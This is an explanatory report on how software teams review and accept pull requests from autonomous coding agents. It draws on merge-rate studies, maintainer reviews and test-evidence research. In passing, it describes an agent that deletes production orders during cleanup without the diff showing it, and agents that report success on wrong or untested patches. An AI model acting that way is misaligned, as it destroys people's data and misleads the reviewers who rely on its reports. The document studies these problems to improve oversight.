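# How People Decide Whether to Accept the Work of Autonomous Coding Agents

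## From an agent's output to a trusted codebase

A coding agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop. It takes a task in ordinary language, plans, edits files, runs commands and submits the result, with little step-by-step direction from a person. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) describe a loop in which the model proposes an action and the software around it executes the action and returns what happened. This repeats until the model submits the task or something stops it. The result is usually a proposed change to a codebase, the source code from which a team builds its software. A person, or a rule that a person wrote earlier, then has to determine whether the change is accepted.

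For decades, programmers have decided whether to accept one another's code, but the volume they now have to review is new. On GitHub, a platform where many teams keep their code, agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposals to add changes to a shared codebase) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. The share may be much lower inside companies. A Harvard study of over 700 software firms, as summarised in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, put it at 10.8% in data ending in March 2026. The study also found that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew by 49% after firms adopted agents.

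### One change, from task to production

In an invented example, an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer whose basket came to exactly 50 euros complains about a delivery charge. The fault is in one line of code, which grants free delivery if `total > 50`. The fix adds one character, changing the condition to `total >= 50`.

The shop keeps its code in a *repository*, which holds the project's files and the history of every revision. A developer writes up the complaint as a task and assigns it to a coding agent. The agent creates a *branch*, which GitHub defines as a parallel version of the repository, so that it can edit without disturbing the version that runs the shop. It corrects the line, adds a test with a basket of exactly 50 euros, and saves both edits as a *commit*. A commit is a recorded change to one or more files, with a note of who made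 it and when. Git, the program that keeps the history, gives each commit a unique 40-character identifier. The *diff* displays what the commit added and removed compared with the previous state. Here it shows one line removed, one line added in its place, and a few new lines for the test.

The agent then opens a *pull request*, which asks to merge its branch into the main branch, which holds the team's shared current version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page for each request shows the description and discussion, the commits, the diff, the results of automated checks, and a box listing anything still blocking the merge.

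A pull request can change during review. Reviewers ask for changes, and the agent responds by adding commits to the same branch. The latest commit is the *head revision*, and people may have approved an earlier one. Suppose a colleague approves the delivery fix at ten o'clock, and at eleven the agent adds a commit that rewrites the tax calculation, which the colleague has not reviewed. SLSA's *Source*, part of a public specification for software supply chain security, therefore requires at its highest level that review cover the final revision, including any changes the author made during review. On GitHub this is optional. If a team turns the option on, GitHub records the diff at approval and cancels the approval if the diff later changes.

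Opening the pull request also starts *continuous integration* (CI), which automatically builds and tests each change. According to Tom's Hardware, typical CI jobs look for leftover to-do notes, format the code, and test that existing functions still work and that the new code works with connected services. For the shop, this might mean running two thousand tests in ten minutes. CI can't determine whether the shop wants to give free delivery at exactly 50 euros, because it checks the code against the tests, and the agent wrote the test for that case.

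The next step is *review*, in which a reviewer on GitHub can comment, request changes or approve. GitHub records an *approval* as the reviewer's consent. The *merge* then applies the branch's changes to the main branch. *Deployment* is a separate, later step that puts the new version on the machines that customers use. Some teams deploy automatically after every merge, and others wait for a release day. Teams can also set a GitHub rule that requires a change to run successfully in a rehearsal environment, usually called staging, before anyone can merge it. If the fix turns out to be a mistake, someone can *revert* it, which on GitHub opens a new pull request that undoes the old one.

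### Branch protection, code owners and separation of duties

Git does not enforce this sequence. By default, anyone with write access could push the delivery fix straight to the main branch. Teams prevent this with *branch protection*, a set of conditions, or *gates*, that the platform enforces before a change can reach a chosen branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can require a certain number of approvals, successful checks, an answer to every comment, or an approval from someone other than the last person to add to the branch.

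How much such a gate blocks depends on its rules and settings. A required check lets a change through even when its status is "neutral" or "skipped" rather than "successful". GitHub's strict setting requires a branch to contain the latest state of the main branch before it can merge, so the tests run on the combined code. Under the loose setting, two changes that each passed alone can break the shop together. Administrators can bypass the rules by default, unless the team removes that exemption.

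A *code owner* is a person or team responsible for part of the repository. A text file named CODEOWNERS lists who owns which files. For example, it might assign everything in the checkout folder to the payments team. GitHub asks the owner for a review whenever a finished pull request changes those files, but the owner's approval isn't required for merging unless an administrator makes it compulsory. If the file lists several owners for the same code, approval from any one of them is enough. GitHub's *About code owners* adds that full protection requires an owner for the CODEOWNERS file too. Otherwise, someone could edit the file to remove the payments team as owner of the checkout folder.

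These settings are based on *separation of duties*, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone, so the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can enforce this through fixed roles that no one may hold together, or at the moment of action, as in the two-person rule, where any authorised user may take the first step and any *other* authorised user the second. Requiring approval from someone other than the author is a case of the two-person rule.

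Coding agents fit awkwardly into this scheme. At the same highest level, SLSA requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to every change on a protected branch. They can be the uploader and one reviewer, or two reviewers. An agent that uploads the delivery fix under its own identity cannot be one of the two, so on a plain reading the shop would need two human reviewers to add one character. The alternative is a standing exception, which SLSA allows for a "trusted robot" such as Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's outside packages. But a trusted robot acts in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person can influence its identity or code. A general-purpose agent that takes free-form instructions from whoever writes the task seems to fit that description poorly.

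### Acceptance and its five steps

The *trusted state* is the code, data and settings that other people and systems rely on without checking them again. For the shop, it includes the main branch, the production database with the customers' orders, and the configuration of the payment service. The agent's own branch is not part of it, because nobody builds on that branch yet. SLSA similarly lets an organisation protect its main and release branches while leaving experimental ones unprotected. *Acceptance* is the decision to add an output to the trusted state.

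In ordinary speech, "she approved it" or "he merged it" can cover five separate acts. On a software team, a different party could perform each one.

| Step | What happens to the delivery fix | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | Corrects the line, writes the test, opens the pull request | The coding agent |
| Reviewing it | Reads the diff and comments that the code does what the description claims | A developer from another team |
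| Deciding to accept it | Confirms that the promise covers baskets of exactly 50 euros, and agrees to the change | The sales manager, who has no GitHub account |
| Submitting the approval | Presses the button | The code owner of the checkout folder |
| Executing the merge | Applies the change to the main branch | GitHub's merge queue |

The last row can occur in practice because GitHub can merge a pull request automatically as soon as it meets every requirement. Busy branches can use a merge queue. Someone with write access adds the pull request to the queue, which tests it on top of the latest main branch and the changes ahead of it. GitHub then merges it without anyone having to watch.

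Where the rules allow it, one careful developer can complete every step after the agent's own in a few minutes, and then the distinctions between the steps hardly matter. They start to matter when different people take the steps or when time passes between them. The code owner can approve the pull request on the sales manager's word, without opening the diff. The sales manager can agree to a version that is two commits out of date. In both cases, the pull request shows the same approval as it would after an hour of close reading.

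Ferris and Bonilla studied one such division of work on a healthcare platform that handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking support for a practice. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built the system alone. One agent wrote the code, and a second agent reviewed it without seeing the first one's conversation. The operator then tried out the change on a private staging copy, and nothing reached production without her explicit approval. The case shows that a person can delegate the preparation and much of the technical review to agents and still keep the decision. However, it covers one operator and one platform, relies partly on her own account, and does not establish that the arrangement led to fewer defects.

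It is harder to say whether she held it on good grounds. Acceptance is *accountable* when it comes from an identifiable person who had grounds for it, could have refused, and answers for the result. The operator could clearly refuse. She also had grounds for accepting a booking page, because she could click through it and see whether it worked. For a backup, she had only reports from other software and could not directly see whether the backup was usable.

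### What a diff leaves out

Before agents, AI programming tools mostly made small suggestions. Kumari, in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, contrasts early assistants, which proposed lines of code or completed functions, with newer agents, which work across many files, run tests and submit code for review. People speak of "accepting" the output in both cases, but accepting a suggested line is very different from accepting changes across many files.

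If the delivery fix comes as a completion, the developer has the faulty line open, the editor proposes `>= 50`, and she presses a key to insert it. She can see the entire output and knows why she wants it, and nothing else has happened on her machine. The fix is not yet in the trusted state, because it is only in her working copy and still has to pass through commit, pull request and review.

An agent may take twenty minutes to arrive at the same one-line fix. To reproduce the fault, it starts the shop's software, installs a missing package, and reads a configuration file that also contains a database password. It places a test order for 50 euros, then cleans up by deleting orders of exactly 50 euros. If the configuration file pointed to the production database, the agent has also deleted real customers' orders. The pull request shows only the corrected line and a sensible test, and every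 check passes.

Even a careful reading of that diff would not reveal the loss, because a diff compares saved states of the files in a repository, and the orders are in a database somewhere else. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the resulting code. They also surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the figure is not an estimate for the profession. But it compares two habits in the same people, and those who reviewed code carefully evidently did not always review actions carefully.

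The order of events also differs, because a pull request waits for a decision, whereas the deletion took effect in the trusted state as soon as the agent ran the command, perhaps an hour before anyone looked at the diff. Rejecting the pull request would not bring the orders back, and reverting it after the merge would only restore the faulty line. The decision that mattered came earlier, when somebody left a working production password within the agent's reach or approved a permission request, probably without thinking of it as accepting anything. The healthcare platform in Ferris and Bonilla's case prevented this by using its architecture and file permissions to keep production data away from the coding agents altogether.

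## What reviewers accept and reject

Suppose the agent instead repairs the shop's delivery charge by leaving the faulty comparison alone and adding a special case above it for baskets of exactly 50 euros. The new test and the other two thousand all pass. A *maintainer*, someone who looks after a codebase and decides what enters it, would probably send this version back, because whoever next raises the threshold will have to find and edit two lines instead of one. But the developer who launched the agent may be in a hurry and merge it four minutes after it appears.

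A change is *mergeable* if a maintainer judges it good enough to merge as it stands. A change can pass its tests and reach the main branch without meeting this standard. Researchers can count thousands of test results and merges from existing records, but a maintainer has to read a change to judge whether it is mergeable, so there is much less evidence about mergeability.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

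METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected some of that evidence in a March 2026 study. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. For each issue, an agent submits a patch (a set of code edits), and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (two from scikit-learn, one each from Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 agent patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

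The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their own projects, and decided whether to merge each patch or request changes. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written it, though they may sometimes have guessed. When they requested changes, they gave a main reason: the patch failed in its *core functionality* (it did not resolve the issue or had bugs), it broke other code, or its *code quality* was poor (for instance, it was verbose or ignored the project's standards). For the main figures, METR assumed that maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the grader. A small side check supports this assumption, since the grader had wrongly rejected valid patches on only one of 27 issues.

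Reviewers are also strict with people. The maintainers reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had in fact merged, and they would have merged only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of these patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches. METR therefore reports each model's result as a share of the human baseline:

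adjusted score = share of patches that maintainers would merge / 68%

If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. The grader's scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the grader.

The division assumes that the maintainers' strictness is noise that affects agents and people equally, which may not be quite right. If a maintainer recognised a human patch as code already in the project, the baseline is too high and the adjusted scores are too low. The baseline is also imprecise. With only 47 patches, its margin of error is roughly 13 points either way, which would put the model in the example between about 42% and 62%.

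The grader's scores averaged 24.2 points higher than the maintainers' adjusted scores and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted ones. These gaps imply average scores of about 58% from the grader and 23% from the maintainers, or 33% after adjustment. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Some patches that passed the tests still failed in their core functionality. For others, the maintainers complained only about code quality, on which GPT-5 did substantially worse than the Anthropic models.

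It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is little evidence of a trend.

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the quality problems, so METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. The setting was also artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers had no continuous integration to consult. The maintainers also ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the study is better evidence that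 patches can pass tests without being mergeable than of how often this happens with newer agents.

### What happens to agents' pull requests in public

Most research on actual merges uses AIDev, a dataset of over 930,000 pull requests that coding agents opened on public GitHub repositories in the first seven months of 2025. Researchers mainly study the 33,596 requests from repositories with more than 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) found that 85.8% of the closed requests from OpenAI's Codex in that subset were merged, compared with 74.6% for Cursor, 71.3% for Claude Code, and only about 55% for Devin and GitHub Copilot. The figure for human requests was 82.6%.

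*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) points out that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open requests through the account of the developer who launched them, while Copilot and Devin use bot accounts. A developer with merge rights can accept work she ordered herself, but someone else has to accept a bot's request. The two groups' acceptance rates therefore partly measure different decisions, so they don't reliably rank the agents' code or show that Codex's is slightly better than people's.

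Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* by matching 567 pull requests labelled as the work of Claude Code with 567 human ones from the same developers and repositories. Projects merged 83.8% of the agent's requests and 91.0% of the human ones. The difference is real but much smaller than the rates for Devin and Copilot would suggest.

Many merges also happen too quickly for much review. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent requests in the AIDev subset were merged within six minutes of opening. Merged requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Speed seems to depend partly on perceived risk. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that merge some work without review skipped review for 69% of agents' test changes but only 25% of their bug fixes.

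You can't tell whether a person read the code from a fast merge or a recorded review. The developer may have read the diff in her editor before the agent opened the pull request, and the recorded review may come from another agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that agents were the only reviewers on 57.63% of the agent pull requests that had any review.

When anyone takes part, it is usually one person. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, a Rochester Institute of Technology study, Raida (2026) analysed 25,264 requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code in 2,361 repositories from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, one developer read the agent's code, made any fixes and merged it, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. That figure measures who handled a request, so it may overstate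 how many were read carefully. Russo found a formal review on only 24.2% of requests in the larger collection from which Raida's sample comes.

Raida told Help Net Security that projects merged requests at about the same rate whether they had a single reviewer (81.2%) or several people handled them (80.3%). These figures don't rule out a benefit from a second reviewer, because the single-reviewer requests were more often new features and the others more often repairs. The data also leave out reverts and later bug fixes, where such a benefit would show up.

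### Why researchers disagree about rejections

Rejections may be better evidence of reviewers' standards than merges are. Several groups have read rejected agent pull requests one by one and sorted them by reason, with very different results. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) used AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars and left out requests that only bots had reviewed. Nakashima and colleagues took 109 rejected requests from each of five agents, plus 109 from humans. Watanabe and colleagues read all 92 rejections in their Claude Code sample.

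| | Peralta and colleagues | Watanabe and colleagues | Nakashima and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected agent requests | 353 | 92 | 545 |
| No visible reason | 33% | 64% | 69% |
| Technical faults, as a share of requests with a visible reason | 53% | 12% | 7% |

The last row is calculated from the published counts. For Peralta and colleagues, technical faults are failing checks, failing tests and reviewers' comments that the change did not work. For the other two groups, they are bugs, poor design and needless complexity.

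Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each group counted as a reason for closing a request. Suppose somebody closes a request that has a failed test and no comments. Peralta and colleagues would treat the failed test as a visible sign of a technical fault. Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the review discussion, so they would count the same request as unexplained. This difference would push both rows of percentages in the direction the table shows.

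The reasons a study finds for rejection also depend on which agents it samples. Devin closes its own requests after seven days of inactivity, and it accounts for 153 of the 353 rejections that Peralta and colleagues read, but only a fifth of the agent rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. Selecting requests by their comments also affects the results. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes a taxonomy in which functional failures dominate among rejected requests that have review comments, although most rejected requests have none.

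The sorting involves judgement. Peralta and colleagues report agreement between raters of about 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Watanabe and colleagues reached only 0.49, so their smaller categories are not very reliable.

All three groups found many rejections that had little to do with the quality of the code. Peralta and colleagues attributed 31.2% of rejections to the workflow, such as duplicates, inactivity or requests opened as a test. Other pull requests were rejected because the project had chosen another solution, or because a developer only wanted to trigger the automated checks. Rejections of human work often go unexplained too, as 62.4% did in Nakashima and colleagues' sample.

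They also list seven reasons that appeared only for agents, including excessive size and distrust of AI-generated code. I would not conclude much from that list. Excessive size accounted for 1.5% of agent rejections. At the same rate, we would expect one or two such cases among 109 human rejections, so finding none is unsurprising.

### Six criteria for a mergeable change

The reasons that do concern the change suggest a working list of what reviewers look for. The first two items come almost directly from METR's categories, and the list splits METR's "code quality" category into fit and maintainability. Relevance and scope appear mainly in the public rejections, because somebody has already decided that they want the benchmark tasks done.

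| Criterion | Question for the reviewer | How the delivery fix could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does it do what the task requires, including in cases the tests omit? | A basket that a voucher reduces to exactly 50 euros still incurs a charge |
| No damage elsewhere | Does everything that worked before still work? | Express delivery uses the same condition and becomes free |
| Relevance | Does the project want this change now? | The shop ended its free-delivery offer last week |
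| Scope | Does it contain only what the task needs, in a size that a person can review? | It also rewrites the tax calculation |
| Fit with the codebase | Does it use the project's existing parts and conventions? | It writes the number 50 into the code, although the shop keeps prices in a settings file |
| Maintainability | Can the next developer understand and change it? | It handles 50 euros as a special case and leaves the faulty line in place |

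*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Haider and Zimmermann that found correctness was the most common theme in comments on agents' pull requests. Revisions show a similar emphasis. Watanabe and colleagues found that 47.7% of revisions to Claude Code's pull requests involved bug fixes, 27.1% refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 23.4% code style.

Fit is harder to judge from a diff because the reviewer must know what else is in the codebase. Farrag checked 92,042 review comments on agents' requests and found that 6.5% mentioned an existing part of the repository outside the change. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. The relationship between repository size and these comments was similar for human requests, so the need for project knowledge is not unique to agents.

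A reviewer may reject a working change only because it doesn't fit the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request in which Copilot added a cache, a store of recent results, so that a program would not keep looking up the user's name and email. The request changed 188 lines in five production files. The maintainer closed it within 90 minutes because the project's query system already had a cache.

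Reviewers may reject a change that does what it promises if it makes little practical difference. In another case from the same study, Copilot cut a module's loading time from about 170 to 13 milliseconds by postponing some of the work until the first start command. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", meaning that every session would do the postponed work anyway, and judged the change not worth making.

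The list omits inactivity, duplicate submission and failure to get a reply. These explain why requests close, but all of them can happen to a good change.

### Which performance fixes projects merge

Performance fixes offer a good test of whether merging tracks these criteria, because they should make software run faster or use less memory, and other people can check this by running the old and new versions. Qi and colleagues searched 71,677 agent requests in a later release of AIDev, using a text filter, then language models, then their own reading, and identified 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 repositories. Of the 1,105 that had closed by October 2025, 57% were merged.

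The best predictor of whether a project merged a performance fix was how often it had merged earlier agent requests. For each fix, Qi and colleagues calculated the share of agent requests merged among those decided before the fix opened. Projects merged 33% of the fixes when that share was 40% or less, 57% when it was between 40% and about 91%, and 84% when it was higher. The pattern remained in a statistical model that also accounted for the agent, the size of the change, its description, its tests and the type of inefficiency.

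A project's history with an agent showed a similar pattern. Projects merged 37% of fixes from an agent they had never dealt with and 70% from one whose work they had merged at least 20 times. Other research suggests that this pattern extends beyond performance fixes. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that attributes of the submitter dominated merge outcomes for both human and agent pull requests. Russo found that rejection varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for human ones.

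This does not prove that a good record causes later merges. A project with a high merge rate may receive better fixes, perhaps because its developers discard bad ones before opening a pull request. The project may also be run by one person who merges her own agent's work. Among the merged Codex fixes in repositories that accepted nearly all agent work, 97% had no review from another account.

Evidence about speed, however, had no detectable effect on whether fixes were merged. Only 11% of fixes included a performance test or benchmark, and projects merged 51% of those, compared with 58% of the fixes that changed no tests. Measurements, such as before-and-after timings, accompanied 15% of merged fixes and 20% of rejected ones, but this difference disappeared once Qi and colleagues accounted for which agent wrote the fix. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected pull requests,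 and they gave no reason for 61% of the rejections.

Merged and rejected fixes did differ in the share of deleted lines among all changed lines, which was 0.26 in merged fixes and 0.15 in rejected ones. A fix that replaces 30 old lines with 32 new ones has a share of 30 / 62, or 0.48, and one that only adds code has a share of zero. The difference held within each of the three largest agents and across repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes. This fits the maintainability criterion, since fixes that replaced existing code were accepted more often than fixes that mostly added new code.

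Comparing descriptions across agents can be misleading. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found that agents' description styles were associated with merge outcomes. Among the performance fixes, rejected requests had longer descriptions than merged ones, with medians of 271 and 97 words. But Codex writes short descriptions and has a high merge rate, while Copilot and Devin write long ones and have lower rates. Within each agent, Qi and colleagues detected no difference in length between merged and rejected fixes.

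### From "merged" to "met the criteria"

Qi and colleagues then ran some of the merged fixes. They chose 30 that changed a test and that they could rebuild, and compared performance before and after each fix on three sizes of input. To meet their standard, a fix had to improve performance by at least 5% and be consistent with any specific figure claimed in the request. Eighteen fixes met it, three improved performance by less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made the software slower.

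They also generated tests for the changed lines. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the software's behaviour in ways the description did not mention. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs the code was supposed to handle. For instance, a permission check could ignore access that a user's role should have inherited. These fixes had been merged, but they were incorrect or broke something elsewhere, whether or not they improved speed.

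The sample was not random, so the 30% failure rate can't be generalized to all merged performance fixes. Small, self-contained fixes were easier to test, and their gains are the most likely to disappear. The study also doesn't show whether maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones. Only six of the 23 rejected fixes that the researchers managed to run performed as claimed, but that test used fewer runs, a different standard and mostly workloads built by an agent.

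People may merge an agent's code with little scrutiny. The owner of one audio project had Codex write code to store the data behind a sound display, so that zooming would not recompute it. He merged the 19-line change four minutes after opening it, with no review or comment. The new code checks for a stored value that it never sets, so the data is still recomputed every time the display is drawn from decoded audio.

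A merge is stronger evidence that a change is good when the project rejects most bad changes. Suppose that in each of two hypothetical projects, half of all submitted changes meet the criteria. The first merges 90% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, so about 82% of its merged changes are good. The second merges 95% of the good changes and 85% of the bad ones, so only about 53% of its merged changes are good. A high merge rate alone does not show that a project is like the second one, because excellent submissions could also produce it. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing how often the project merges bad changes.

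In projects that decide case by case, merges do seem to provide some information about the code. Qi and colleagues gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, without revealing which was which. Both fixes in a pair came from the same agent and repository. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because it was easier to read or added less machinery. Some of these public pull requests may have been in the model's training data, and the merged fixes may include improvements made during review. Even so, the decisions were probably related to the code.

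Even when a merged change meets every criterion, the merge does not show that the agent's original submission did, because the work may have improved during review. In 15.4% of the merged requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, a reviewer had either given feedback that led the agent to revise its work or added commits directly.

Rejection is also not reliable evidence that a request failed the criteria. Qi and colleagues compared agent and human requests of every kind in five repositories and found that projects merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the humans'. Among requests approved by someone other than the author, the rates were 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Among those without such approval, the rates were 12% and 61%, mostly because human authors merged their own work. Excluding merges by the author, the overall rates were 39% for agents and 35% for humans.

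In one of the five repositories, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, duplicated information in a language model's prompt. The request received an automated review two minutes later but no approval, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the request after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

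## What tests, checks and agents' reports can show

The colleague who approved the two deleted lines could read the whole change in seven minutes. With larger changes, a reviewer relies more on what comes with the code, such as passed tests, a clean security scan or the agent's own summary. An observation like these is *evidence* for accepting a change if it would probably have come out differently had the change been wrong. Its strength is a ratio:

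strength = chance of the observation if the change is right / chance of the observation if the change is wrong

If a test would pass either way, the ratio is 1 and the reviewer has learned nothing from it.

### A pagination fix with green tests

Suppose the online shop lists a customer's past orders twenty to a page, newest first. A customer with 45 orders complains that she can't reach her five oldest. The code calculates the number of pages as `total // 20`, which drops the remainder, so 45 orders get two pages. The agent changes the line to `total // 20 + 1`, which gives three. This is right for 45 orders, but it gives one page too many whenever the total is a multiple of 20. A customer with exactly 40 orders now gets an empty third page.

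The agent adds two tests. One checks that the first page lists 20 orders, and the other checks that 45 orders make three pages. Both pass, and so do the shop's two thousand existing tests.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Who controls it | How it misses the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The agent considers the task finished | The agent | The agent never thought of 40 orders |
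| Tests the agent wrote | The code gives the expected results on the chosen inputs | The agent | They use 45 orders |
| Existing tests | Whatever they cover still works | The team, unless the agent can edit them | None of them counts pages |
| Static and security checks | The code breaks none of the tool's rules | Whoever sets the rules | The new line is valid code |
| A run on real data | The change works for the records tried | Whoever picks the records | No customer in the sample has a multiple of 20 orders |
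| A measurement | The page is fast enough under a given load | Whoever picks the load | An empty page loads quickly |
| A second agent's review | Another model found no serious fault | Whoever picks the model and what it sees | It also reads `+ 1` as the missing last page |

An agent's report is weaker evidence than tests or checks, because agents also report success on wrong changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all its trials, but an external check found that it had solved only 44%. A report is still useful for finding out what the agent tried, if somebody checks it against the repository.

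Static checks examine code without running it to find problems such as mismatched types or known security mistakes. GitLab, which runs a code-hosting platform, recommends running them while the agent is still writing, so that people and other agents can spend their time on questions that need judgement. One such question is how many pages 40 orders should fill, which no general-purpose rule covers.

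Running the change on real data can be strong or weak evidence, depending on which records are checked. Suppose a developer opens the order lists of five customers on the staging copy and they all look right. If the numbers of orders were spread evenly, one customer in twenty would have a multiple of 20. The chance that all five lists would look right despite the error would be 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the strength of the evidence would be 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3. It's probably lower in practice, because most customers have only a few orders. A script that looks for an empty last page in every customer's list would almost certainly find the error, and it might take only a few minutes longer.

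A measurement supports a claim about speed or memory, though most of the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied came without one.

### Tests that fail before the fix

The agent's first-page test passes on the old code as well as the new, so it is not evidence that the change fixed the customer's problem. The 45-order test fails on the old code, which gives two pages, and passes on the new code, which shows that the change fixed the case she reported.

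Xu and Wu (2026) automated this comparison in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*. They recorded the checks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit in 643 attempts at 110 repair tasks. They separated each check from the agent's changes to the software and replayed it on the original faulty code, the agent's version and the developers' fix. Of the 2,548 comparable passing checks, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code. Among attempts without added feedback, 23.8% ended with the agent submitting a patch without any passing check that could distinguish it from the faulty code.

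A check that fails on the faulty code and passes on the agent's can still be wrong. Of the checks that did this, 26.9% also failed on the developers' fix. In the shop, a test that expects *three* pages for 40 orders would fail on the old code and pass on the agent's, but it would also fail on a correct repair.

Xu and Wu also tried telling the agent which of its passing checks passed on the faulty code too. With this feedback, 13.6% of attempts ended with only uninformative checks, compared with 21.4% when the agent got a general reminder to think about its evidence. The feedback gave reviewers better evidence but did not detectably improve the patches, as the agent solved about 66% of tasks either way. With a second model, the feedback had no detectable benefit over the reminder.

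Passing the right tests isn't conclusive either. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at the first passing self-test in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model. Even when the agent had run the file that holds the benchmark's hidden tests, 28% of the patches failed those tests, compared with 40% when it had run other tests from the repository.

A patch can pass tests written by the same agent and still be wrong, because the same misunderstanding can shape both the patch and the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which some patches passed model-generated tests but failed an evaluation that the models had not seen. This happened with 50 of 229 passing patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o. A test also becomes weaker evidence once an agent has used its result to revise the patch, because the agent may have fitted the patch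 to the test.

### Breaking the code on purpose

*Mutation testing* makes small deliberate changes to the code and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass after a change, they don't check whatever it broke. The 45-order test fails after removing the `+ 1` from the agent's line, but it still passes after changing the page size from 20 to 21, because `45 // 21 + 1` is also three.

A test needs a total near a page boundary, such as 40 or 41, to catch that second mutation. With 41 orders, the agent's code gives three pages and the mutated code gives two, so the test catches the mutation but not the off-by-one error. With 40, a developer who works out the answer by hand will get two pages and see the agent's code return three. Here mutation testing leads the developer to the faulty code but does not find the error itself.

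It can't tell whether an expected result is correct. The mistaken test that wants three pages for 40 orders would catch both mutations.

The benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) grades agents' tests partly by whether the tests catch deliberately broken code. More capable models wrote fewer tests and aimed them at specific gaps, so the number of new tests in a pull request is a poor guide to their value.

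Old tests can keep passing after the code changes, even when they no longer check the updated behaviour. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests of this kind. The agents relied on test failures to guide their work.

### Checks at the right level

Even a good test can check the wrong level of the design. A test of the page arithmetic does little to check a change to how the order list queries the database. The V-Model, an older scheme from systems engineering, pairs each level of design with its own kind of check. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used it to compare 1,454 agent pull requests with 1,454 human ones from the same 741 repositories, opened within 90 days of each other and as similar in size as possible.

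At three levels, a language model judged whether each pull request contained both the work and the matching check. At the fourth, a fixed rule looked for changed code and a related test file. The table gives the share of pull requests that had both, counting only those to which the level applied. The adjusted gap compares agent and human pull requests with the same mix of sizes, linked issues and included tests.

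| Work and matching check | Agents | Humans | Adjusted gap, in points | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement, with evidence that the change meets it | 26.8% | 10.0% | +6.8 | 4% |
| System behaviour, with an end-to-end test | 33.0% | 15.0% | +10.7 | 32% |
| Interface between parts, with an integration test | 28.0% | 11.7% | +10.8 | 60% |
| Logic of one module, with a unit test (fixed rule) | 57.7% | 51.6% | −1.2 | 44% |

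Dautovi and Wu predicted that agents would leave work without its check more often. Agents did so less often at all four levels, although the difference for interfaces was not statistically significant.

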